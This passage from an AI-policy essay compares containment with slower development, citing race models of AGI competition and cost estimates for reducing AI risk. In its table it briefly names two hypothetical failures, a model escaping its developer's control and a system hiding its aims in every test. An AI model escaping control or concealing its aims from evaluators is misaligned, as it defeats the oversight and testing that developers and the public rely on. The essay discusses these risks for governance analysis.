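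Gan leaves out rivals, who are central to the other model. Standard investment theory advises waiting when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, the fear of coming second outweighs this reason to wait.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Being first is very valuable, but an unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everyone. As more companies join, each spends a larger share on speed, and the risk of catastrophe increases. When there are enough companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused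 by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

The number of companies also determines whether more resources help. More resources always bring AGI sooner. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), they can also make it safer when there are few companies, because each can then put more into safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few companies, unless it restricts only capability research, as the compute caps described earlier would.

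Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. Mergers conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to avoid depending on a few AI models. Binding commitments do not, because they slow the race without removing any company. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that convincingly promises to go slower leads its rivals to slow down too.

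### Conditions that favour each approach

The arguments and models above point to different answers for different kinds of failure.

| Situation | Better approach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People can repair the harm, or it has a low ceiling | Containment | The pharmacy's agent merges two customers' records |
| The harm is permanent but grows with use | Containment, with a small trial first | A medical system gives some patients bad advice |
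| The dangerous ability is already widely available | Containment by likely targets | A published model finds flaws in old software |
| One failure could be permanent and very large, and more time would reveal the fault | Slower development | A new model might escape its developer's control |
| One failure could be permanent and very large, and only use would reveal the fault | No development until there is a safer way to learn | A system hides its aims in every test |
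| Defences would work but are not yet in place | Both | Hospitals need months to replace vulnerable equipment |

The last situation is probably the most common, and the two sides disagree less about it than their general positions suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare and restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. Carlsmith wants technical safety work to continue during any slowdown.

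Both approaches are also necessary when one flaw could make many companies' agents fail at once. A developer can reduce this danger by releasing an update to a few companies first, which limits the speed of deployment and makes each company's own containment more effective.

When people can't tell which row of the table applies, they can still prepare for more than one. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while governments build their capacity to act. Cost is a weak objection to preparing for more than one situation. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

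A stronger objection is that governments may use precautionary powers too readily or keep expanding them. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would ban open models or restrict where researchers may work. A law could address this objection by separating the power to inspect from the power to halt development. Inspectors could start work now, while an order to halt development would be subject to the limits Perez proposes for emergency orders, including stated reasons and an expiry date.
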